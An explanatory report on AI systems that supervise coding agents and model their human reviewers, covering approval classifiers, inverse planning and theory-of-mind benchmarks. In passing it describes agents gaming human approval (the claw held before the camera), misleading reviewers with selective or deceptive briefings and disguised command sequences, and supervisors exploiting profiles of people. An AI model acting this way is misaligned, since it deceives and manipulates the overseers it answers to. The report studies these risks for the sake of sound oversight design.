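# AI supervisors that model the people they oversee: uses, required capabilities and risks

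## Who supervises whom, and what counts as a model of a person

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. It reads files, runs commands, calls other programs and responds to the results. Companies that use agents usually want a person to check the important steps. An arrangement is called human-in-the-loop if a person must take part before the system acts or learns. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions. In aviation the person is there to prevent accidents, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply responses that become training data. An approval button in a coding tool can serve all three purposes at once.

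Some newer arrangements put a second AI system between the agents and the person. This supervising AI watches the agents and decides what to allow, block, question or pass on. It may also watch the person and hold a human model, meaning any internal estimate it uses to predict or explain what people do. The model can help it judge whether someone is likely to get a decision right before it sends them that decision. Better human models can make supervision better informed, but they also contain knowledge about people that the system, or whoever runs it, could use against them.

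### A company with coding agents

Suppose a company has several coding agents working on its software. Each agent proposes actions, such as installing a package, deleting a branch or deploying to production. The supervising AI examines each proposed action before it runs. It lets most through, blocks a few and escalates some to a human reviewer, an engineer who approves or rejects the action. Unlike ordinary approval tools, the supervising AI also judges how far to rely on the reviewer's answer. It can treat the answer as final, ask her for a reason or bring in a second engineer.

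Everything except that last step is already on the market. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one version, for the company's coding agent. Read-only operations and edits inside the project folder run without a check. A language-model classifier examines everything else in two passes. The first gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. A blocked agent receives the denial and looks for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the human. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes a similar system. When the agent asks to act outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it normally works, the request goes to a separate reviewer agent. The documentation says this changes who reviews the request without giving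 the agent more permissions.

Anthropic's classifier already models people in one narrow respect, by reading the user's messages to work out what the user has authorised. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Anthropic does not describe any estimate of how reliable the user is when a question reaches her.

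### Why hand supervision to an AI

The argument for doing so predates these products. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a Cambridge University Press chapter written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, Tallinn and Ngo argue that training an AI to do what people want takes more human judgements of its behaviour than developers can collect. They propose that users keep supplying evaluations after release, but argue that even this eventually won't be enough, because the more capable a system becomes, the harder it is for a person to tell whether it is behaving as intended. Systems will also make decisions faster and generate more data than people can keep up with.

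That leaves help from other AI systems, which Tallinn and Ngo divide into tools and delegates. A tool extends human judgement. A reward model, for example, learns to imitate human ratings and then scores behaviour that nobody has time to watch. A delegate takes over the job of supervising another AI, which they call recursive supervision. They claim neither idea as their own, and they describe recursive supervision as speculative. The company's supervising AI is a tool when it sorts the reviewer's queue and a delegate when it blocks an action without asking her.

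The argument has since become a practical one because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names the resulting failure "oversight saturation" and adds that the load compounds with the number of agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human approval of each action "impossible by construction" once an agent plans and acts across a long task.

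People can approve every action an AI agent takes, but they don't reliably review each one. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files, and users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them.

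The company that sells the classifier also commissioned that study, and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The evidence supports replacing inattentive approval with the classifier, but it doesn't show how the classifier compares with a careful engineer who has time to read.

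### People who answer for the system that watches them

In the example, the supervising AI and the reviewer oversee each other. The AI watches the agents and the reviewer, and the reviewer rules on whatever the AI escalates. Someone at the company, who may well be the reviewer or her manager, also sets the AI's rules, reads its logs and can switch it off.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity, which technology may support, and splits it into layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs before harm occurs. Systemic overseers look at behaviour in aggregate and recalibrate or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. At the company, the reviewer belongs to the first layer, the engineer who tunes the supervising AI to the second, and a compliance officer to the third. Gaube and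 colleagues stress that one person can fill several of these roles.

That allowance matters more when the technology scores the overseers. Suppose the supervising AI's estimate of the reviewer determines how much her objections count, and only she is in a position to object to the estimate. If the AI wrongly rates her as unreliable, it will also discount her objection to that rating, so the mistake can persist. Responsibility also becomes less clear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a condition called tracing, under which a system's behaviour must lead back to a human who understood it and could influence it. If the supervising AI discounts the reviewer's rejection and a bad deployment goes ahead, the decision traces back to whoever chose the discounting rule rather than to her, and that person may have chosen it months earlier with no particular case in mind.

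Besides reviewers, a supervising AI may watch users, the people who instruct agents. With users, the useful question is what they meant. It may also watch people who are subject to an AI's decisions but neither instruct nor review it, such as job applicants facing an automated screening system. A smaller example comes from one of Anthropic's cases, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

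People in these roles have different powers. A reviewer can refuse and a user can rephrase, but a governed person can often only appeal afterwards. The supervising AI also needs different knowledge for each role. To protect the colleague, it needs to know who owns the job and almost nothing about the owner's mind. In practice the roles overlap. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on the fact that the user of a coding agent is usually also its overseer. A model of that person built for one role can then be used for the other. For example, the estimate that helps interpret a user's instructions can also predict which requests she will approve without much scrutiny.

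### Monitoring, oversight and control

Writers use "oversight" and related terms inconsistently. For Gaube and colleagues, monitoring means observing a system against some benchmark, intervention means acting on what one finds, and oversight requires both. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, instead distinguish control from oversight by time and level. Control is operational and happens before or during an action, to prevent failure. Oversight happens afterwards, or belongs to policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. They call the two together "supervision".

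When the reviewer stops a deletion, Gaube and colleagues would call it real-time oversight, while Manheim and Homewood would call it human control. Both would say that an engineer who checks last month's approvals for mistakes is doing oversight. An engineer who only watches the log, with no power to stop anything, is monitoring. Manheim and Homewood concede that the boundary between control and oversight depends partly on where one draws the edge of the system. A factory line followed by quality control can count as a production process with an outside check, or as a single process with a human in the loop. They are more critical of the label "human in the loop", since some systems include a person as a formality and were never designed to take that person's judgement into account.

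OpenAI uses both control and oversight. Its reviewer agent acts before a command runs, while a separate monitor reads the company's internal coding sessions afterwards. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human teams, and many of these came from deliberate internal testing. With less delay, the same monitor could check actions before they happen, which would make it a form of control.

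The information a supervising AI needs about people depends partly on timing. It can audit a reviewer afterwards using records of her decisions and their outcomes. To decide now whether to trust her answer on a particular deployment, it needs more current information about her.

### Four kinds of human model

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, take from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. She needs the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise the risk (epistemic access), command of her own conduct, so that she is not exhausted or drunk (self-control), and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The company can look up the first in its permission settings. The other three concern the reviewer herself, so the supervising AI would have to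 estimate them.

Models of people differ in how much of this they are meant to capture. The grading below is original to this report. Each kind adds to the one above it, and the entries about the reviewer are invented.

| Kind | What it holds | What the supervising AI would store about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Track-record model | How often a person or group has been right or wrong on a kind of task | Caught 9 of 12 planted errors in database changes |
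| State model | Also the person's present condition, such as attention, workload or fatigue | On her sixtieth request today, answering within three seconds |
| Belief model | Also what the person believes and wants in the case at hand | Thinks this database is a test copy; wants the release out tonight |
| Personal profile | A lasting, detailed picture of one individual's character, values, habits and weaknesses | Gives way to senior colleagues; prides herself on never delaying a release |

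Anthropic's experiment shows that the first two kinds of model require little. The testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and that rate is a track-record model of the group. Grouping their results by the number of earlier prompts gives a crude state model, in which the catch rate falls from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a state model in a simulated guard for coding agents. In that model, the reviewer is fully reliable up to a set number of requests and becomes less reliable as more arrive. None of these models involves guessing what a person thinks.

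The belief model is different because it requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Developmental psychologists test this ability in children with the false-belief test. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has kept track of what Sally believes, separately from the facts, and used that belief to predict what she will do, while one who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is. The test uses a false belief because both methods would give the same answer if Sally's belief were true.

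In a similar case at the company, the reviewer checks a branch and sees that only the agent has worked on it. Ten minutes later, another engineer adds a day's work to the same branch. The agent then proposes to overwrite it, and the reviewer approves. A track-record model predicts the approval because she approves most things. A belief model has a better basis for the prediction, because it represents her belief that only the agent has worked on the branch. It also implies that this belief is out of date, so the sensible response is to tell her what changed and ask again.

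Tallinn and Ngo define alignment as an AI's trying to do what a human wants. They treat some theory of mind as a precondition, since an AI cannot try to do what someone wants unless it can ascribe wants to them. They note that people disagree about what counts as theory of mind, with some attributing it even to simple animals, and they leave the question open. For the supervising AI, a behavioural criterion is enough to start with, namely whether its predictions change when the reviewer's information differs from the facts.

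A personal profile needs no further leap of that kind, but it differs from a belief model in how long it lasts. The company could delete a belief model once the branch is safe, whereas a profile persists across the reviewer's cases and includes traits irrelevant to whether a given command is dangerous.

### Approval and what people want on reflection

An approval is the act of saying yes to a particular description at a particular moment. A reflective preference is what the same person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter over. The reviewer approved overwriting the branch, but on reflection she would not have wanted it overwritten.

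Tallinn and Ngo describe an experiment in which an AI got a person's approval during training without doing the task. The person was rewarding the AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the AI learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to have a grip.

Coding tools face less obvious versions of this problem. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a bundle of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as consent to a forced overwrite of the shared history. Approval rates also vary with what users are asked to approve, as Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people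 send plans back to improve them, but a 3% rejection rate is poor evidence of what users would have said if they had looked closely.

Approvals remain the easiest thing to measure. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI says it measured the usability of its reviewer agent by comparing the agent's acceptance rate with requests that users had approved. This is a sensible way to measure how often the tool gets in people's way, but it would be a bad guide to what people want, because a system that learned only to match past approvals would learn the careless ones too. OpenAI tested safety separately, on partly synthetic data, because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous cases.

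Tallinn and Ngo advise against having the supervising AI serve the reflective preference directly, even if approval is a weak signal. They would have it align with the person's intentions, within the scope of the task the person has delegated. They choose intentions from the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. An AI that aims at someone's ideal preferences may conclude that it understands them better than the person does, and may then hide information or disobey.

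From this, Tallinn and Ngo derive a principle of deference, that we should be wary of AI systems that take actions their human principals have explicitly told them not to take. In the wider sense, deference means letting a human decision stand even when the supervising AI's own estimate favors a different one. Tallinn and Ngo's principle is narrower and deliberately asymmetric, because it leaves an AI free to hold back from something a person has ordered. The supervising AI may pause a deletion that the reviewer approved, but may not carry out one that she refused. This looks right for deletions, since a pause does much less harm than a lost database. It is harder to accept when she refuses an urgent security patch.

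## Why and how a supervisor infers what people believe and intend

Suppose the reviewer approves a command that will delete the company's production database. She may have misread the command and thought the database was a test copy, or she may have clicked without reading. It's also possible that the database was deliberately targeted, either by the reviewer because of a grudge or by someone who stole her password. In each case the log shows the same approval, with her name and the time.

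The right response depends on which explanation is true. Someone who misread the command needs evidence, such as the name of the server and the number of customers whose records it holds. Someone who has stopped reading because she is tired won't read the evidence either, so she needs a rest while a colleague takes over her queue. If the person intends the harm, the supervising AI should hold the command and alert someone else. A tired engineer who is reported as a saboteur is unlikely to trust the system again, and asking a real saboteur to recheck the command warns him that it has been noticed.

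The basic argument for a belief model is that the right response to a bad approval depends on why the person gave it. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention, biased judgement and limited expertise among the bottlenecks in human supervision. A reviewer with limited expertise may read a command carefully and still be unable to tell whether it is safe. She needs help from a colleague who knows the system, not a rest or an alarm.

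### When records of behaviour are enough

One could argue that the company doesn't need to infer what reviewers are thinking. It can record how often they catch errors and what happens after each remedy. If people who answer within three seconds catch more errors after a break, the supervising AI can recommend breaks without inferring what they were thinking. Anthropic measured a drop in catch rates over a session, which is already a reason to try this. Records are also easier to check than claims about beliefs, and less intrusive.

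In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in simulated driving. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes. Trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead, and a human driver follows behind. The robot does best if it merges into the left lane in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room.

One version of the robot used a theory of mind. It assumed that the driver was pursuing a weighted mix of aims, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and estimated the weights. Another version used a neural network to predict the driver's movements directly from past movements. Both versions began with data from a driver alone on the road.

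The robot with the theory of mind could merge in front from the start, because it predicted that a driver who wants to avoid collisions would brake for it. The robot that used a neural network to predict the driver had no examples of drivers reacting to another car, so it waited and merged behind. Collecting more data from its own driving didn't help, since a robot that always waits never sees anyone make room. It caught up only when the researchers gave it data from the ideal manoeuvre, and even then it needed roughly ten times as much data. A third robot, which learned by trial and error without predicting the driver, used several orders of magnitude more data and still performed much worse.

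Swamy and colleagues then made the theory of mind wrong on purpose. They gave the simulated driver blind spots, a tendency to panic or a determination to stay ahead of the robot. The theory-of-mind robot still did well, and in most cases the network matched it once it had enough data. Swamy and colleagues attribute part of the robot's success to luck. Its model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than he did, and this error happened to offset the robot's planning only a few steps ahead. They expect that the network would usually do better given enough data of the right kind. All the drivers were simulated, so the experiment is better evidence about how the methods learn than about how people behave.

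At the company, records should be enough for decisions that repeat. Engineers approve thousands of package installations and problems show up quickly, so a track-record model can learn from the results. A belief model is more useful in new or rare cases, such as a branch that changed ten minutes ago or an attempt at sabotage. OpenAI found too few dangerous cases in its internal traffic even to test its reviewer agent properly, so a company is unlikely to learn about saboteurs from its own statistics.

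If the supervising AI rates the reviewer poorly on database changes and stops sending them to her, it falls into the same trap as the robot, because it collects no further data that could correct the rating.

### Bayesian inverse planning

Planning goes from beliefs and goals to actions. A person who wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen walks to the kitchen. Inverse planning starts from the walk and works back to the belief and the goal. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) credits the Bayesian form of this idea to the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum. In its simplest form it is an application of Bayes' rule:

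P(beliefs, goals | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, goals) × P(beliefs, goals)

The last term is the prior, or how plausible a combination of beliefs and goals was before the person acted. The middle term is the likelihood, or the probability that someone with those beliefs and goals would act this way. Multiplying the two for each combination and dividing by the total, so the results add up to 1, gives the posterior on the left.

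The likelihood is where the theory of mind comes in, because it requires an account of how people act on what they believe. The usual account is that people tend to choose what serves their goals, with some random error. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version that amounts to:

P(action | beliefs, goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the best plan that starts with this action)

The cost depends on the situation as the person believes it to be. β sets how reliably she picks the option with the lowest cost. If β is large, she almost always picks it, and if β is close to zero, she picks at random.

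A belief model needs a reasonable estimate of the reviewer's attention before it can learn much from her answers. In the example of the branch that another engineer added to after the reviewer had checked it, suppose that refusing the overwrite has a utility of −1 because of the delay. Approving it has a utility of 0 if only the agent has worked on the branch, and −5 if it destroys a colleague's work. These values are invented. With β = 1, a reviewer who believes the branch is the agent's alone approves with probability 0.73, while one who knows about the colleague's work approves with probability 0.02. Approval is therefore about 40 times as likely from a reviewer with the false belief. With β = 0.1, which would describe someone barely paying attention, the two probabilities are 0.52 and 0.40, so her approval is almost no evidence of what she believes.

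Beliefs also change as people look at things. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) represents a person's belief as a probability distribution over possible states of the world. The distribution initially covers every place an object could be, and the method revises it with each new observation. To track the reviewer's beliefs this way, the supervising AI would need to know which files she opened and when.

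### An approval within two seconds

In the case of the deleted database, suppose the approval arrived two seconds after the request. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of approval within two seconds | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She misread the command | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.17 |
| She did not read it | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.168 | 0.80 |
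| She wants the harm | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.03 |

The chance in the first row is low because someone who misreads a command still has to read it, which usually takes longer than two seconds. A saboteur already knows what the command does, but might pause to look natural. The products add up to 0.209, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Before the approval arrived, misreading was the best guess, and the supervising AI would have done best to show the person evidence. After the approval, it should hold the command and suggest a break.

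Suppose the security team has just warned that someone stole a reviewer's password. The prior for wanting the harm rises from 0.02 to 0.20, and the other two shrink in proportion, to about 0.57 and 0.23. The posteriors become roughly 0.13 for misreading, 0.61 for not reading and 0.27 for wanting the harm. Not reading is still the most likely explanation, but suggesting a break is no longer enough. With a chance of sabotage above one in four and a production database at stake, the supervising AI should call security. The right response depends on how much harm each mistake would do as well as on which explanation is most probable.

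The likelihoods matter just as much as the priors. If the command is four words long, a person could easily read and misread it in two seconds. If that likelihood rises from 0.05 to 0.40 and the priors stay at their original values, misreading becomes the leading explanation, with a probability of 0.62, and evidence is again the better remedy.

A bigger problem is that the calculation divides all the probability among the listed explanations. Perhaps the reviewer helped to plan the deletion last week and knows that the company has retired this database. That explanation isn't in the table, so it gets no probability, however well it fits. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that partly addresses this by proposing which mental variables a case involves and revising its proposal as it goes. The total of the products is also a useful check. When it is close to zero, none of the listed explanations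 made her behaviour likely, and there is little reason to trust the posteriors.

### How goals and errors can explain the same actions

Any action has many possible explanations, and inverse planning narrows them down by assuming that people are roughly rational. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that the usual formula allows for random slips but leaves out systematic errors, which people often make. An AI may not be able to work out both what someone wants and how she goes wrong, however long it observes her.

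*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a supervisor can't infer what a person wants from observing her behaviour alone. It models the person as a reward function R, which states what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her skills and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is.

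That planner is absurd, but more ordinary planners cause the same problem. Suppose the reviewer approves overwrites of shared branches when the command includes the "force" option, which switches off a check that protects other people's work, and refuses them when it doesn't. Two reviewers could behave this way for very different reasons.

| What she wants | What she believes about the option | With the option | Without it |
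|---|---|---|---|
| To protect colleagues' work | It adds a safety check (false) | Approves | Refuses |
| To destroy colleagues' work | It removes a safety check (true) | Approves | Refuses |

No number of further approvals of this kind would distinguish the two. The example is related to a general result. For any pair (p, R), let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p does with its negative. Then (−p, −R) predicts exactly the same behaviour as (p, R). This means that a person who competently pursues her aims acts just like someone who has the opposite aims and always does the reverse of what would achieve them.

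Choosing the simplest explanation may not reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that flipping both signs adds almost nothing to the length. Some of the shortest explanations are also useless, such as that the person wants nothing and just does what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of human goals and errors is more complex than these, because it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

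This further claim is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, so it is weaker than the rest. A sensible account might be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, since the brains that produce the behaviour are complicated too. But the sign-flipping result holds even if the conjecture is false.

An AI can still predict what people will do, so a track-record model is unaffected. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already predicts perfectly, and the problem remains. The difficulty arises when the supervising AI has to choose between showing the reviewer evidence and reporting her.

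The supervisor can tell her what the force option does and see whether she keeps approving it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes a related case for going beyond passive observation, because a biased user in one environment can be indistinguishable from an unbiased user in another where the rewards have a different scale. Telling her helps only if the supervisor assumes something about how saboteurs react to the test, since a saboteur who realises that someone is watching will also stop approving the option.

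Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They concern which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and a supervisor can't learn them from observation. People must share many of them, or they would not agree as often as they do about what others want. In the worked example, the prior of 0.02 for wanting the harm is a normative assumption, and someone at the company would have to choose it and be accountable for it.

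People's beliefs are easier to infer when their goal is already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this in the context of economics, where estimating preferences from choices raises the same problem. In tennis, for example, one can reasonably assume that the server wants to win the game, and then use their choice of serves to estimate what they expect each one to achieve. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that applied a similar idea to driving, using the fact that nobody wants to hit obstacles to estimate a driver's skill.

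The company could do this by planting harmful commands in the queue. It knows that a well-meaning reviewer would want to reject them, so her answers give evidence about her attention and knowledge. They give much less evidence about her intentions, because a careful saboteur would also reject the planted commands.

### Learning people's errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked how much an algorithm could learn about people's biases from data with only a few added assumptions. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The sensible interpretation is that she underestimated the work. An algorithm that assumes people make only random mistakes can't distinguish this from a desire to finish even later. An algorithm that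 assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it attributes her behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards, it may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and an AI trying to help might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

In the experiment, simulated agents moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly, while others looked only a short distance ahead, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version with random noise. A neural network learned how the agents planned and then inferred the rewards from their behaviour. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a planner could collect using that method's inferred rewards.

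Assuming that the agents planned perfectly gave an average of 67%, and assuming random noise gave 80%. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards raised this to about 90%. A version without known rewards, which initially assumed that the agents were close to perfect and then adjusted, reached about 86%. Without that starting assumption, the average fell to 3% at best. As the impossibility result would suggest, the same data became nearly useless when nothing tied the agents' behaviour to their goals.

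The learned planners, which used a neural network, did worse on agents that planned perfectly, scoring about 87% where an exact planning formula scored 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases, and they recommend combining data with known facts about human error. But the exact formula scored about 9% on agents whose only fault was random noise. The agents were also much simpler than people. Each kept the same bias across all its tasks, whereas a reviewer might be careful with databases and careless with package installations.

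Later work suggests that bias can sometimes help an observer infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent beside a hole, with two rewards nearby that are risky to reach. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward it prefers, so an observer learns nothing about its preference. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it wants more. Its mistake reveals its goal, as long as the observer knows which mistake it is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adds that a situation that invites bias doesn't bias every answer given in it. Methods that discount all the answers from such a situation therefore also discount the unbiased ones.

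In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) argues that his earlier result does not mean nobody can know anything about what people want. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for an algorithm to make sense of psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written about each other. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases overlap so much in the brain that the labels fail to generalise. A supervising AI built on a language model in effect relies on the optimistic scenario, because its training text is full of people explaining one another. Measurements are needed to determine whether this approach works.

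In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people approve with what they do themselves, since some biases affect one more than the other. The company could easily try this. If the reviewer approves forced overwrites for agents but never force-overwrites shared branches herself, inattention becomes a more likely explanation than malice.

### What the reviewer believes about the agent

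The reviewer also has beliefs about the agent, including what it is trying to do and why it chose this approach. To brief her well, the supervising AI has to estimate those beliefs too.

Subbarao Kambhampati and other researchers in human-aware planning have worked out what such a briefing should contain. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) uses the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arms and lower its torso before it can move. Someone who doesn't know this sees a pointless extra step. The plan is the best one under the robot's model of the task, but not under the person's. An explanation is the smallest change to the person's model that makes the plan best under that model too. Here it is enough to tell the person that the robot can't move with its arms out.

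A coding agent might propose to switch off the payments service before it changes a database table. The plan looks reckless to the reviewer because she believes the change takes a second. If the change actually locks the table for ten minutes, the agent only needs to tell her that. A full account of its reasoning would probably obscure that fact. The agent could instead adopt the plan she expects, but that would break the payments service and leave her false belief in place. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) studies this trade-off between behaving as people expect and correcting their expectations.

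The early work assumed that the robot had the person's model in a formal language. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic and uses a language model to estimate, from the user's question, where the user's model differs from the robot's. The supervising AI could do something similar when the reviewer asks why the service has to go down.

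A supervisor should not assume that people interpret an agent's behavior as an ideal Bayesian would. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) compared people's guesses about a robot's goal with those of standard inverse planning, and found that the two matched less well as the task became more complex. A model that included people's preference for predictable plans fitted their guesses better.

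A more serious weakness for oversight is that the robot is assumed to be right. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) describes an explanation as a request for changes to the human's model, with the robot's model as the starting point, although the exchange may reveal that the robot was wrong. The company employs a reviewer largely to catch such errors. Her surprise may be the only sign that the agent has misunderstood the database, so a briefing designed to prevent that surprise could let the mistake go unnoticed.

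The same method could produce misleading explanations. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan also seem best to her. The search for an explanation covers only information consistent with the robot's model. Without that restriction, it could return whichever falsehood would win her approval with the least effort. For example, the claim that the table locks for ten minutes would persuade her whether or not it was true.

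Even with the restriction, a briefing could contain only true statements and still leave out the one that would have made her refuse. It would be safer to judge briefings by whether reviewers reject bad plans after reading them than by how often reviewers agree.

An agent could also mislead through its actions. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses inverse planning to model how viewers will interpret animated characters, so that an animator can choose movements that convey the intended goal. A coding agent could use the same reasoning to pick a sequence of commands that looks like routine maintenance. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, concludes that better theory of mind may help people and AI systems cooperate, but may also lead to deception and manipulation.

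### What the supervising AI would have to be able to do

Choosing the right response to an approval, and briefing the reviewer before she gives it, would take at least five abilities.

1. Tracking who has seen what. The supervising AI has to know that the reviewer opened the branch before the other engineer's work arrived. Logs supply much of this, but they record what was on her screen and not what she took in.
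2. Separating error from intent. Behaviour alone won't settle this, so the system needs explicit assumptions about what people in her position usually want, and the company needs a way to challenge them.
3. Predicting action from belief. A system may correctly report that she thinks the database is a test copy and still predict that she will refuse to delete it, because it knows that the database is real. It would then fail to warn her in time.
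4. Modelling beliefs about the AI. These include beliefs about the supervising AI itself. If the reviewer thinks that it has already blocked everything dangerous, she has less reason to read what it sends her.
5. Knowing when the estimate is poor. This applies when the reviewer is new, when no listed explanation fits, or when a small change in a prior would reverse the response. The supervising AI can then hold the command and ask a second engineer, which is a reasonable step whether the reviewer was mistaken, tired or malicious.

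## How well current AI systems model people

Researchers have mostly tested two of the five abilities that a supervising AI needs: tracking who has seen what, and predicting what someone will do from what they believe. Current language models do the first well in short stories but are less reliable at the second.

### Stories, conversations and household videos

In the oldest tests, a model reads a version of the Sally and Anne story and says where Sally will look for her marble. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that the psychologist Michal Kosinski found GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old, and that GPT-4 later did about as well as children of six or seven under stricter controls. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models using step-by-step reasoning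 now come close to full marks on several of the older story tests.

*FANToM* (2023) uses conversations instead. People join and leave a group chat, so some miss part of the conversation, like a reviewer who joins a discussion of a code change halfway through. The model has to work out who knows a given fact and who could answer a question about it. People answer 87.5% of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning step by step, scored 40.5%, though the two averages cover slightly different sets of questions.

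Two newer tests combine text with video of simulated households. In MMToM-QA, one person searches a home for something, and the model has to infer what the person believes or wants. MuMA-ToM involves several people who act and talk, and adds questions about whether one person is trying to help or hinder another. When MuMA-ToM was new, multimodal models scored 50 to 56% on it and people scored 93.5%, according to *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026).

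*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. GPT-5.4 scores 85.5% on MuMA-ToM without special help, and 73.8% on MMToM-QA, where people score 93.0%. On MMToM-QA, it answers 98.0% of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 49.7% of the questions about goals, which is no better than guessing between two options.

Liao and colleagues also describe a typical mistake. Jessica knows a magazine is on the table but tells Kevin it is in the bedroom cabinet. A model that ignores what Jessica knows may conclude that she was trying to help. Their remedy is to keep a separate store of evidence for each person, containing only what that person saw, heard or did, labelled by source. With these stores and rules about which evidence bears on which question, GPT-5.4 scores slightly above people on both tests.

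### Tracking the world and representing beliefs

A model may answer wrongly about what someone believes because it misread the story, lost track of where things were, or failed to work out what the person would conclude. PDDL-Mind, a method Yi and colleagues first released in April 2026, separates these causes. A language model translates the story into a list of simple events, such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling. An ordinary program then runs through the events in order, ignores any that could not have happened at that point, and records where everything is and what each person has seen or heard. The language model answers the question from this record.

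| System | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o, with the story rewritten as events | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o, with the program's record as well | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning step by step | 69.4% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the full method | 90.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without special help | 73.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4, with a store of evidence for each person | 95.5% | 94.6% |
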